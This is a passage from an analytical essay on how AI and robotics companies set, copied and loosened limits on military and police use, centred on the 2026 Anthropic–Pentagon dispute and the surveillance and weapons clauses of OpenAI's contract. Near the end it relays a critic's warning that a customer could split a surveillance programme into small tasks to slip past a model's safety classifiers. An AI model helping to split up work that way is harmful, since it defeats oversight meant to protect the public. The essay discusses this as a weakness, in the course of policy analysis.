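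Smith acknowledged this problem, saying the country would not necessarily be better off if every responsible company left the market to those "not prepared to make a stand", and he asked Congress to act. Boston banned government use of the technology that month. Democrats in Congress introduced a bill to restrict it, but Congress did not pass the national law that Microsoft was waiting for.

Of the three limits, Microsoft's has lasted best. The company kept the 2020 ban in its product documentation, and in May 2024 it applied the same rule to its Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers build software on OpenAI's models, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Bans Police Use of AI Service for Facial Recognition*.

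Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in May 2021, but the pause covers less than its first announcement suggested. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* compared archived copies of Rekognition's terms and found that by 26 June 2020, sixteen days after the announcement, they limited the pause to police use of face comparison in criminal investigations. In January 2024 a Justice Department inventory disclosed that the FBI was adapting Rekognition to find weapons, explosives and nudity in images. The entry did not mention faces, and Amazon said it showed no breach of the pause. The FBI declined to say whether it could use the face functions, so outsiders could not check.

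IBM had made the broadest promise and was the first to return to facial recognition. Wilding revealed in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that the company signed a £54.7 million contract in 2023 to build a biometrics platform for the British government, with face matching for immigration officers and police. The platform compares one person's photograph with a whole database, the type of facial recognition that IBM had said in September 2020 was most likely to serve mass surveillance. IBM replied that the platform could not process video to find faces in a crowd, and that it had given up only "general purpose" products. TechSpot found that IBM's 2020 letter had by then disappeared from its website, apparently in early 2022.

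Both companies could defend their later conduct by citing a phrase in their own rules. The phrases "general purpose" and "criminal investigations" attracted little attention in June 2020, but they later determined which contracts each company could accept. A company that follows another's example can get most of the credit when it announces a limit and settle the details later.

### The robot makers' pledge

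In October 2022 six companies published a joint letter promising not to add weapons to their general-purpose robots or help others do so. The signers were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. They also promised to review customers' plans where possible and to look for technical features that would make weapons harder to attach. They said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves.

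The six companies signed together, so none had to go first. But Ghost Robotics, an American company that sells robot dogs to armed forces, did not sign. It had exhibited a robot dog carrying a rifle a year earlier, so military buyers already had a supplier.

Later evidence on compliance mostly concerns Unitree. In 2023 American marines test-fired a rocket launcher from a robot dog that appeared to be a Unitree model. In May 2024, during an exercise with Cambodia, Chinese soldiers showed robot dogs carrying rifles that also resembled Unitree's machines. Unitree has denied selling to the Chinese military. The denial may well be true, because its robots are cheap and widely available, and an army can buy one through a reseller and attach a gun. The signers controlled their own sales and designs but had little influence over how a robot was used after someone had bought it.

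### The loosening of 2024 and 2025

By 2023 several developers of language models had written military limits into their usage policies. OpenAI listed "military and warfare" among its forbidden uses. Meta did much the same for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download. Google's principles may have influenced OpenAI and Meta, but neither company had much military business at the time, so the bans were easy to write.

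OpenAI was the first to relax its limits, removing "military and warfare" from the banned uses in its policy in January 2024. It kept a rule against using its models to develop weapons or injure people. It said the old wording had hindered useful national security work, such as a cybersecurity project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons company, on defences against drones.

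Anthropic announced in June 2024 that it would make exceptions to its usage policy for selected government agencies, for example to let them analyse foreign intelligence. It kept its bans on designing or using weapons and on domestic surveillance. On 7 November it said it would work with Palantir and Amazon to supply Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies.

Three days before that announcement, Meta had opened Llama to US agencies and contractors working on national security, despite its policy's general ban on military use. Reuters had just reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an older version of Llama. Meta could not stop people who had downloaded the model from ignoring its policy, so the ban mainly restrained users who respected it, including American contractors. The report made the ban awkward for Meta, but the company had probably been preparing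 the change for some time, since its announcement named more than ten partner companies.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its bans on weapons and surveillance. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as part of a gradual shift in the company's position. Hassabis, who had signed the 2018 pledge, co-wrote the announcement, citing global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead. Google now promised to proceed where the likely benefits substantially outweighed the foreseeable risks, which its own managers would judge case by case. The 2018 principles had applied a similar test to technologies that might cause general harm, but had excluded weapons outright.

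### Imitation or the same incentives?

The timing and terms of the changes give little support to the idea that the companies copied each other. If they had, we would expect later companies to respond fairly quickly and adopt similar terms. Meta and Anthropic made their November 2024 announcements three days apart, far too close together for either to have arranged its partnerships in response to the other. Google waited almost thirteen months after OpenAI's change. OpenAI kept a ban on developing weapons, Anthropic kept bans on both weapons development and domestic surveillance, and Google dropped both of its prohibitions.

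The companies did face similar incentives. Their models had become good enough to help analysts with large amounts of text, and the government was willing to pay. The war in Ukraine had also made military AI look more useful and, to many people, more justified. Kraus calls the war a breakthrough for Maven, which helped one American army corps pass 267 possible targets to Ukrainian forces in a single day. Executives also publicly cited competition with China as a reason to change course, much more than they had in 2018. By July 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI had each won a Pentagon contract the same size as Anthropic's.

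Separate motives probably explain most of the loosening, but each change also made the next one easier. A company that drops a limit alone attracts all the criticism, while the fourth can describe its decision as normal. In the two-developer example, this lowers r, the loss from accepting unrestricted use. At Google, r had probably fallen for internal reasons too. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that the company later shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made protest harder to organise.

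Limits spread more readily when companies had little business to lose. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had few police customers, and all three limited sales of facial recognition within a week in June 2020. Microsoft had substantial military business in 2018 and refused to follow Google, and facial recognition companies that depended on police contracts also refused to adopt limits. With so few cases, other explanations are possible. The public protests of June 2020 were far larger than any over Maven, and may have mattered more than the amount of business at stake.

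The government also did not formally punish any of these companies for its limits. Google lost the Maven work and later won a share of a larger contract. The earlier cases therefore provide evidence about competitors taking over abandoned business, but almost none about whether penalizing one company deters the others.

| Limit | First mover | Followers | Who still supplied the customer | What became of it |
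|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving Project Maven, June 2018 | Google | Apple, quietly, in 2020 | Palantir, Microsoft, Amazon | Google shared a Pentagon cloud contract from December 2022 |
| Ban on AI for weapons and some surveillance, June 2018 | Google | Newer developers by 2023, perhaps independently | Microsoft, Amazon, Palantir | Google removed it in February 2025 |
| Autonomous weapons pledge, July 2018 | Future of Life Institute | Over 160 organisations at launch, few with weapons business | Companies that did not sign | Still public, with no enforcement |
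| Police facial recognition, June 2020 | IBM | Amazon and Microsoft, within three days | Clearview AI, NEC, Cognitec and others | IBM took a UK contract in 2023; Amazon narrowed its ban; Microsoft kept and extended its own |
| No weapons on general-purpose robots, October 2022 | Six companies jointly | No major military supplier | Ghost Robotics | Armies armed robots resembling Unitree's in 2023 and 2024 |
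| Bans on military use of language models, by 2023 | OpenAI, Meta | Limits varied by developer | Specialist defence companies | OpenAI and Meta relaxed them in 2024 |

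## What did Anthropic refuse, and how did the government respond?

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and agreed to almost everything else. In response, the government told every federal agency to stop using Claude and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. This designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it excludes the supplier's products from covered government systems. As of September 2026, Anthropic was the only American company to have received it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of one of the resulting lawsuits, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

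That lawsuit made public much of what the two sides had said in private. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court record also contains three months of emails between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, who led the talks for the Pentagon. The Next Web reported that the emails came out at the end of June.

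### How the negotiations began

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers whose usage policy was looser than the commercial one. The policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits don't seem to have worried the Pentagon at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed the two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

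Michael took over the Pentagon's AI work that August and read the suppliers' contracts. He told Pirate Wires (2026), an online publication, that he had found "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do", including planning attacks with missiles or bombs. He decided to renegotiate with every supplier of AI models. In the autumn, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform. The Pentagon said Anthropic must first drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". According to Built In, a technology news site, the Pentagon made the same demand of OpenAI, Google and xAI. But Claude was then the only model cleared for classified work, so Anthropic was the hardest supplier to replace.

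Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions during the talks, which left only two in dispute. Michael and Amodei exchanged draft contract language from early December until 4 March, and Lin describes their private negotiations as consistently respectful. On 15 January Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of "how these particular models behave" and did not second-guess the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. In one email, Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its principle of lawful use. Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) shows that a month later Amodei worried that "some of our intent may have gotten lost" in the exchanges over legal language. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

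### What Anthropic would and would not allow

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published on 26 February, gave a different reason for each of the company's red lines.

Amodei's stated objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly that today's best models "are simply not reliable enough" to power them, and he wrote that the guardrails they would need did not exist. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those in use in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. In principle, Anthropic could have lifted this restriction one day if the models improved. Reliability probably wasn't Amodei's only concern, though, because in a January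 essay about surveillance and autonomous weapons he had called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments.

The objection to surveillance would have remained with better models, and would probably have grown stronger. Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. He objected to using AI to build profiles of Americans from purchased data, and argued that to the extent this was legal, the law had not caught up with AI. In the emails, he also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

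These limits left the military a great deal of freedom. It could use Claude to analyse intelligence, run simulations, plan operations and suggest targets, as long as a person decided whether to attack. In a June interview with Bloomberg, Amodei said he didn't know whether Claude had been used in an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but that such a use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines.

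For Pentagon work, both limits existed only as written policy. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also built them into Claude, but Lin treated it as undisputed that the company had no technical means of enforcing the policy. Claude Gov included a tool that scored prompts for risk, but the tool could not block anything and Anthropic could not see the scores. The Pentagon was demanding that Anthropic give up a promise that Anthropic could not check, so it is a little surprising that the dispute was so fierce. Both sides seem to have cared a good deal about who had the right to set the rule.

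### The Pentagon's case

Michael gave a long account of the dispute on the Ruthless Podcast. The pseudonymous blogger CDR Salamander, who had helped plan coalition operations in Kabul, published a transcript with approving comments in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* in August 2026.

Michael's basic argument was that suppliers have no authority to set rules for the military. When the military buys a plane from Boeing or Lockheed, he said, the military decides where to fly it. In his view, Congress passes the laws and the president signs them, so a supplier that adds its own conditions is making rules for the armed forces that nobody voted for. Amodei accepted much of this. He wrote that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he wanted to exclude two general kinds of use, which he thought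 was different from interfering in operations.

The comparison with a plane works better against Anthropic's red line on surveillance than against its red line on weapons. Aircraft makers tell their customers the speeds and loads beyond which a plane is unsafe, and Anthropic made a similar point about unreliable weapons. Refusing to assist lawful surveillance is closer to telling the customer where to fly.

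Michael also argued that restrictions could fail the military in an emergency. He asked Anthropic to imagine a swarm of drones attacking a base at night, when only an automated laser could react in time, or a hypersonic missile that left 90 seconds to respond. Anthropic offered exceptions. According to SecurityWeek, Michael said these could not work because he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. CDR Salamander compared Anthropic's terms to the conditions that governments placed on their troops in Afghanistan. Under those conditions, a planner might have 2,500 coalition soldiers in a district but be able to send only 100 into combat. A commander who relied on several AI suppliers, each with its own list of forbidden uses, could face a similar problem.

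The two sides disagree about how Anthropic responded to the missile example. According to Michael, someone from the company told him in December to call whenever he needed an exception, which would be useless with a missile in the air. Anthropic called this account "patently false". It told Semafor that every version of its proposed contract would have allowed missile defence (*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*). Michael says 20 people heard the remark. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policies, though this doesn't rule out a careless remark in a meeting.

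Even if Anthropic's version is correct, Michael identified a real drafting problem. A laser that shoots down drones without waiting for a person is autonomous in the ordinary sense, and Directive 3000.09 itself has exemptions for such defences. A contract that banned autonomous weapons without similar exemptions could have left a base undefended. The parties could probably have written these exemptions, since Anthropic accepted missile defence, but Michael wanted a clause that did not require anyone to foresee the right ones.

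His third concern was dependence on a single supplier. American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro on 3 January in an operation that used Palantir's software, which includes Claude. Afterwards an Anthropic executive asked someone at Palantir about Claude's role. Michael said Palantir took the question as a hint that Anthropic might withdraw the software or add a restriction if it disapproved of an operation, and that Palantir reported the exchange to the Pentagon. Anthropic replied that it had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners. Before the Pentagon imposed any penalty, Amodei also told it that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes defence leaders' shock at how much the military relied on Anthropic.

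The concern about relying on one supplier holds whichever version of the Palantir conversation is right. A sole supplier can go bankrupt, change owners or change its mind, and a military at war can't wait for a replacement. But the obvious remedy is to buy from more suppliers, which the Pentagon was free to do and had already begun. Dependence on Anthropic was therefore a good reason to bring in OpenAI, but a much weaker reason to keep Anthropic out of the rest of the government.

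Rinehart (2026) takes a similar position in *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute. He considers it reasonable for the state, rather than a private company, to determine lawful military use, but he objects to retaliation against a company that declines the new terms. He also thinks the Pentagon harmed itself by turning down joint research, because it gave up a chance to learn how to test the models it was buying.

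### The ultimatum

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until late afternoon on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

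Amodei refused on Thursday, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. These views are hard to reconcile, but both threats still put pressure on Anthropic, because either would have harmed the company if it refused.

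At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but he gave the Pentagon and other heavy users six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor, supplier or partner could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours.

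Michael's account on the podcast differs from the documents. He said Hegseth had given Anthropic a week, but it was three days. He also said the company had pulled out while comparing Trump, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman to dictators. In his public refusal, Amodei did neither, and said he strongly preferred to continue working with the Pentagon.

Michael may have been thinking of an internal memo that Amodei wrote after the penalty and that leaked on 4 March. In it, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater" and wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the memo's tone. The podcast is therefore a better source on the Pentagon's grievances than on the order of events.

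### Threats and formal penalties

The formal designation was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. He signed it on 3 March, and it excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems, either directly or as a subcontractor. The law he used gives the defense secretary no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with a company. Amodei told customers on 5 March that even military contractors could keep using Claude for other work. On the same day, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems by 1 September, and applied the ban to the department's contracts with defense companies.

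| Measure | Threat or announcement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Hegseth raised it on 24 February | He did not use it |
| Supply chain risk designation | Hegseth threatened it on 24 February | He signed it on 3 March |
| Ban on all dealings by military contractors | Hegseth announced it on 27 February | The designation covered only work on national security systems |
| Ban across the federal government | Trump ordered it on 27 February | Agencies began cutting access that day; Lin suspended the ban on 26 March |
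| Removal from the Pentagon | Trump and Hegseth allowed six months | The chief information officer ordered removal within 180 days |

The talks continued during all this. On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote "I think we are very close here". Two days earlier, Michael had signed a memo describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security. Lin found the memo and the message difficult to reconcile, though a negotiator who saw the designation mainly as a way to apply pressure might have seen no conflict. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) later reported that many people at Anthropic, or advising Amodei, thought a deal had been very close. But it also reported that Hegseth still insisted on "all lawful uses", and the two sides did not reach an agreement.

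### The government's position after March

The government was soon divided over Anthropic. Some federal leaders told Axios privately in March that they wanted its models for warfare and cyber defence. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it offered for defensive cybersecurity, and Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. News reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos. Lin noted that the government submitted no evidence explaining why it would seek this help from a company it considered an intolerable risk.

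In late August Lin struck down the March designation and the wider bans. On 2 September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Axios, "We trust Anthropic", and said the company had done what the administration asked, without specifying what that was. Michael replied the next day that Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). It was still designated despite Lin's ruling because the Pentagon had also designated it under a second law. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that second designation, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The government's appeal in the California case was still open in October.

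The Pentagon said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Palantir's Maven software. In late October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement. The reports they cite of the military struggling to remove Claude from critical systems date from March, early in the 180 days. The Pentagon may since have removed Claude without finding an equally good replacement. Going into the final months of 2026, it still demanded "all lawful uses" and the second designation remained in force, even as other officials spoke warmly of Anthropic.

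### Was the penalty a message to other developers?

Officials had an obvious reason to make refusal look damaging to a developer, because OpenAI and Google could have asked for the same two limits if Anthropic kept them. Six days before the deadline, Fortune (2026) reported that only xAI had accepted use for "all lawful purposes" and that the other developers still had restrictions.

Some of the government's actions also make more sense as punishment than as protection. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates mortgage finance companies and has no military role, announced it was ending all use of Anthropic's products. Hegseth tried to forbid contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military. He and Trump also announced the penalties on social media before officials had made the findings the law requires. Lin found little explanation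 for this haste except a wish to make "a public example" of the company.

Officials' public statements often extended beyond Anthropic too. Before the deadline, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote, "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms" of operational decisions, as Fortune (2026) reported. Hegseth said that troops would never be hostages to "the ideological whims of Big Tech". Neither man named OpenAI or Google, but executives there could reasonably have thought both remarks applied to them.

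Lin concluded that the government punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which would send a narrower message than "do not refuse". She thought it plausible that officials would have quietly made a deal once the punishment was over. Michael's memo supports her conclusion. He listed Anthropic's insistence on its terms among the reasons for the designation, but also accused it of using the talks for public relations and of behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He told Pirate Wires that he suspected Anthropic of leaking the dispute to recruit OpenAI's researchers and win over customers who disliked Trump. The Pentagon had also used the press. In January, reporters quoted Hegseth saying that it would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

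If the Pentagon objected mainly to Anthropic refusing in public, another developer might still have hoped to negotiate the same limits in private. But private limits don't assure other developers that anyone would join them in refusing. Penalizing public refusal would therefore make coordination harder, even if the Pentagon was willing to accept some limits privately.

The government denies that it was punishing speech. Its lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately. The appeals court in Washington found that the second designation did not violate Anthropic's free speech rights, so Lin's view of the motive is not settled law. Officials may also have been thinking mainly of Anthropic, since Michael's email of 4 March is easier to explain if the designation was meant to win concessions from the company than if it was meant only to warn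 its competitors.

Older political grievances further complicate the message. On the podcast, Michael began his account with the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which he said Anthropic had helped to write, and he called the company that administration's "anointed" winner. Amodei's leaked memo listed both the company's support for AI regulation and its red lines among the reasons for its treatment. A developer on better terms with the White House could have concluded that it would be treated less harshly for the same refusal.

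Whatever officials intended, other companies took the penalty as a threat. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Trump's June memorandum put the threat of lost contracts in writing, so developers no longer had to guess the government's general attitude from what had happened to Anthropic.

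## Did OpenAI's contract keep Anthropic's limits or undercut them?

OpenAI's contract ended up with a surveillance limit fairly close to the one Anthropic wanted, but only after OpenAI reopened the contract under public criticism. The written limit on autonomous weapons was much weaker because it forbade only what the Pentagon's own rules already forbade, and OpenAI relied on technical measures for any further restriction. OpenAI also negotiated while Anthropic was still holding out, which made it easier for the Pentagon to let the talks with Anthropic fail.

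### How the deal came about

OpenAI was already discussing classified work with the Pentagon, and the talks sped up as the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). *How talks between anthropic and the Defense Dept. fell apart*, by Frenkel, Metz and Barnes, reports that Altman and Michael spoke by phone on Wednesday 25 February, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum, and had a rough framework within a day. Michael later told The New Yorker that he had needed alternatives quickly and had called Altman, who "was willing to jump", according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site.

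On Thursday evening Altman wrote to his staff that OpenAI had the same red lines as Anthropic and that the dispute had become "an issue for the whole industry". In the same memo he said he would seek a classified deal that excluded only uses that were "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments". His examples were autonomous offensive weapons and domestic surveillance. He was already defining the limits by what the law allows and where the model runs, whereas Anthropic wanted to exclude the two uses outright. That difference was easy to miss on Friday, when *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (Bond and Brumfiel, 2026, for NPR) reported that Altman shared Anthropic's limits.

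That afternoon Altman told a staff meeting that an agreement was emerging (Goldman 2026, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*). At 10 p.m., nearly five hours after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, Altman was on the phone with Michael settling the details. He then announced the deal and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

Altman defended Anthropic. He told the Pentagon that designating the company would chill the Pentagon's relations with the technology industry, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz, 2026). He later publicly called the designation "a very bad decision". In a Q&A on X on Saturday night, he also admitted that his own deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*).

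By then OpenAI had published part of the contract, and critics had found gaps in it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Altman went back to Michael, and that by Monday 2 March the two sides had agreed on additional wording but had not yet formally signed it. Altman told staff that the first announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

### What the surveillance clauses allow

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines. The company's technology may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons systems, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring of citizens. The post also includes the contract clauses meant to secure these limits. OpenAI said government rules prevented it from publishing the rest of the contract, though the government has since released some records of suppliers' contracts under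 freedom of information law.

| Subject | What Anthropic sought | OpenAI's terms, 28 February | Change on 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Lawful uses other than its two red lines | "All lawful purposes" | None |
| Surveillance of Americans | A binding promise not to use Claude on commercial bulk data about Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", as consistent with existing law and directives | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with commercially acquired personal data |
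| Military intelligence agencies | The National Security Agency (NSA) could use Claude on material collected under foreign-intelligence law | No exclusion in the published clauses | The Pentagon affirmed that they would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons with today's models | No independent direction of such weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | None |
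| High-stakes decisions | Not one of its red lines | No decisions that need human approval under the same authorities | None |

The February wording would probably have let a military agency use a model to identify a city's residents from purchased phone location records. The agency could have argued that data on sale to anyone was not "private information", and that monitoring under its own rules was not "unconstrained". Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, told a questioner on Saturday that the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyse commercial data at scale. But Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* pointed out that the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought location data from Americans' phones without warrants, and had concluded that the *Carpenter* ruling did not prohibit this.

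The March wording closes most of this gap. It explicitly names commercially acquired data, and it omits the word "mass", so on its face it covers surveillance of one person as well as of a city. It also records how the Pentagon understands the limit, which should make a looser interpretation harder to defend later.

Critics focused on the words "intentionally" and "deliberately". EFF, a digital rights group, noted that the government has insisted for years that programmes aimed at foreigners pick up Americans' communications only incidentally. If the agency searches the city's records for people who met a suspected foreign agent, it may end up with profiles of thousands of residents and say it never intended to watch them. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, thinks this wording could "swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines domestic surveillance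 or regulates such incidental results. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) also argues that the opening phrase, "consistent with applicable laws", lets the Pentagon decide what the limit means.

Anthropic's proposal would have restricted a type of data, while OpenAI's clause restricts a purpose. The Internet Governance Project (2026) describes Anthropic's request as a ban on the bulk collection of Americans' publicly available information. A rule about data is easier to apply because nobody has to establish an analyst's intent, but it can also prohibit harmless work. Michael complained that Anthropic's language would have stopped Pentagon employees from searching LinkedIn or using public databases to recruit. Looking up a job applicant is not surveillance in any ordinary sense, so if he described the draft accurately, the Pentagon had a practical reason to prefer OpenAI's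 version.

On Friday afternoon Michael wanted Anthropic to permit the collection and analysis of bulk location and browsing data about Americans. By Monday he had agreed with OpenAI not to use such data to track Americans deliberately. Either the Pentagon gave OpenAI what it had refused Anthropic three days earlier, or it thought the new clause conceded little. A Pentagon official told Axios that the added language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place", which fits either explanation. Personal hostility may also have mattered. One of OpenAI's national security officials told the Friday staff meeting that Amodei had offended the Pentagon's leaders, partly through his blog posts.

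The exclusion of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies may be the most concrete gain of 2 March. It would presumably cover the Defense Intelligence Agency, the known buyer of phone location data. OpenAI's arrangement was stricter on this point than Anthropic's offer, because Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. But OpenAI said the Pentagon had "affirmed" the exclusion and did not include it in the new clauses it quoted. Metz notes that OpenAI could also sign a separate agreement with the NSA at any time.

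### The weapons clause and the date of the rules

OpenAI did not renegotiate the weapons clause, which bars the Pentagon from using the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 does not require a human decision before each attack, so the Pentagon could approve a weapon that picks its own targets and connect it to an OpenAI model without breaching the clause. Anthropic's limit would have prohibited this. The clause on high-stakes decisions similarly covers only decisions that already require human approval under some existing authority.

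Understanding AI calls the weapons language toothless but doubts that this matters much yet, because frontier models need too much computing power to fit inside a drone and nobody has optimised them for real-time targeting. That seems right for weapons that carry their own model, but it is less reassuring for a contract that might last for years.

OpenAI says the contract fixes the rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by changing its own policy. This began to matter in practice in June, when Trump's memorandum ordered a rewrite of the directive. The published text supports OpenAI only in part. It cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing autonomous systems, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote on X that the Pentagon can change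 its policies whenever it wants and that the released language does not hold it to the current ones. But he thought the contract seemed to bind the Pentagon to existing interpretations of surveillance law.

Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* quotes OpenAI's national security lead as saying the company "intended" the phrase to refer to the law at the time of signing. In a dispute, OpenAI would need to show that the Pentagon had agreed to that meaning, and the published clauses don't clearly show that it did.

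### Enforcement outside the contract

OpenAI's executives accepted that contract language was not the main protection. Mulligan said usage policies alone "are not a guarantee of anything", and argued that Anthropic had relied on them because its classified models had reduced safeguards. Judge Lin later found that Anthropic could not technically enforce its policy, which gives that criticism some support. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought people at Anthropic had "unrealistic expectations for the contract stuff".

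OpenAI instead runs its models only on cloud servers, not on "edge" devices such as drones. It keeps control of what it calls its safety stack, which includes classifiers that block forbidden requests and the model's training. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the government's users. Altman told staff that the government would not make OpenAI override a model's refusal to do a task.

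OpenAI mainly addresses concerns about autonomous weapons by restricting its models to the cloud, because it says such weapons need a model on the device. That is true of a missile or a drone that has lost its radio link, but a model in a distant data centre can choose the target for a drone that stays connected. Anthropic had considered a cloud-only arrangement and rejected it for this reason, according to The Decoder. The Decoder also notes that the Pentagon is trying to move cloud computing closer to the battlefield.

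Tillipman thinks the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection, since it can stop a forbidden use before it happens. But she asks which term prevails if a filter blocks something lawful. Hegseth's January strategy memorandum suggests that the Pentagon would expect the lawful use to go ahead. Under the June memorandum, OpenAI may also need government approval to update its classifiers. Altman told staff in early March that the arrangement depended on the quality of OpenAI's products. He hoped that having the best models would keep the government interested "even if our safety stack annoys them", and he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

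Understanding AI warns that a determined customer could also divide a surveillance programme into small tasks, so that no single copy of the model received enough information to recognise it. OpenAI's engineers with security clearances might notice, but to tell anyone outside they would have to disclose a classified programme, risking their careers and possibly prosecution.

If OpenAI did discover a violation, it says it could terminate the contract, which would stop later uses but not undo the violation. Tillipman explains that under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier in a dispute usually has to keep performing and seek money afterwards. Anthropic's 2025 award was an "other transaction", a more flexible agreement in which the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. OpenAI has not said which kind it signed. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told Metz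 that OpenAI could at most cancel its service and sue for damages. Even cancelling might be hard in wartime. The Washington Post reported that officials were prepared to use government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

Anthropic's preferred contract would have had the same weak remedies. Its flat ban would have made a breach easier to prove, but with fewer technical controls, Anthropic would have been less likely to detect one. The weakness of termination is therefore a good reason to doubt OpenAI's confidence that violations "cannot happen", but little reason to prefer Anthropic's approach.

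### Did OpenAI weaken Anthropic's position?

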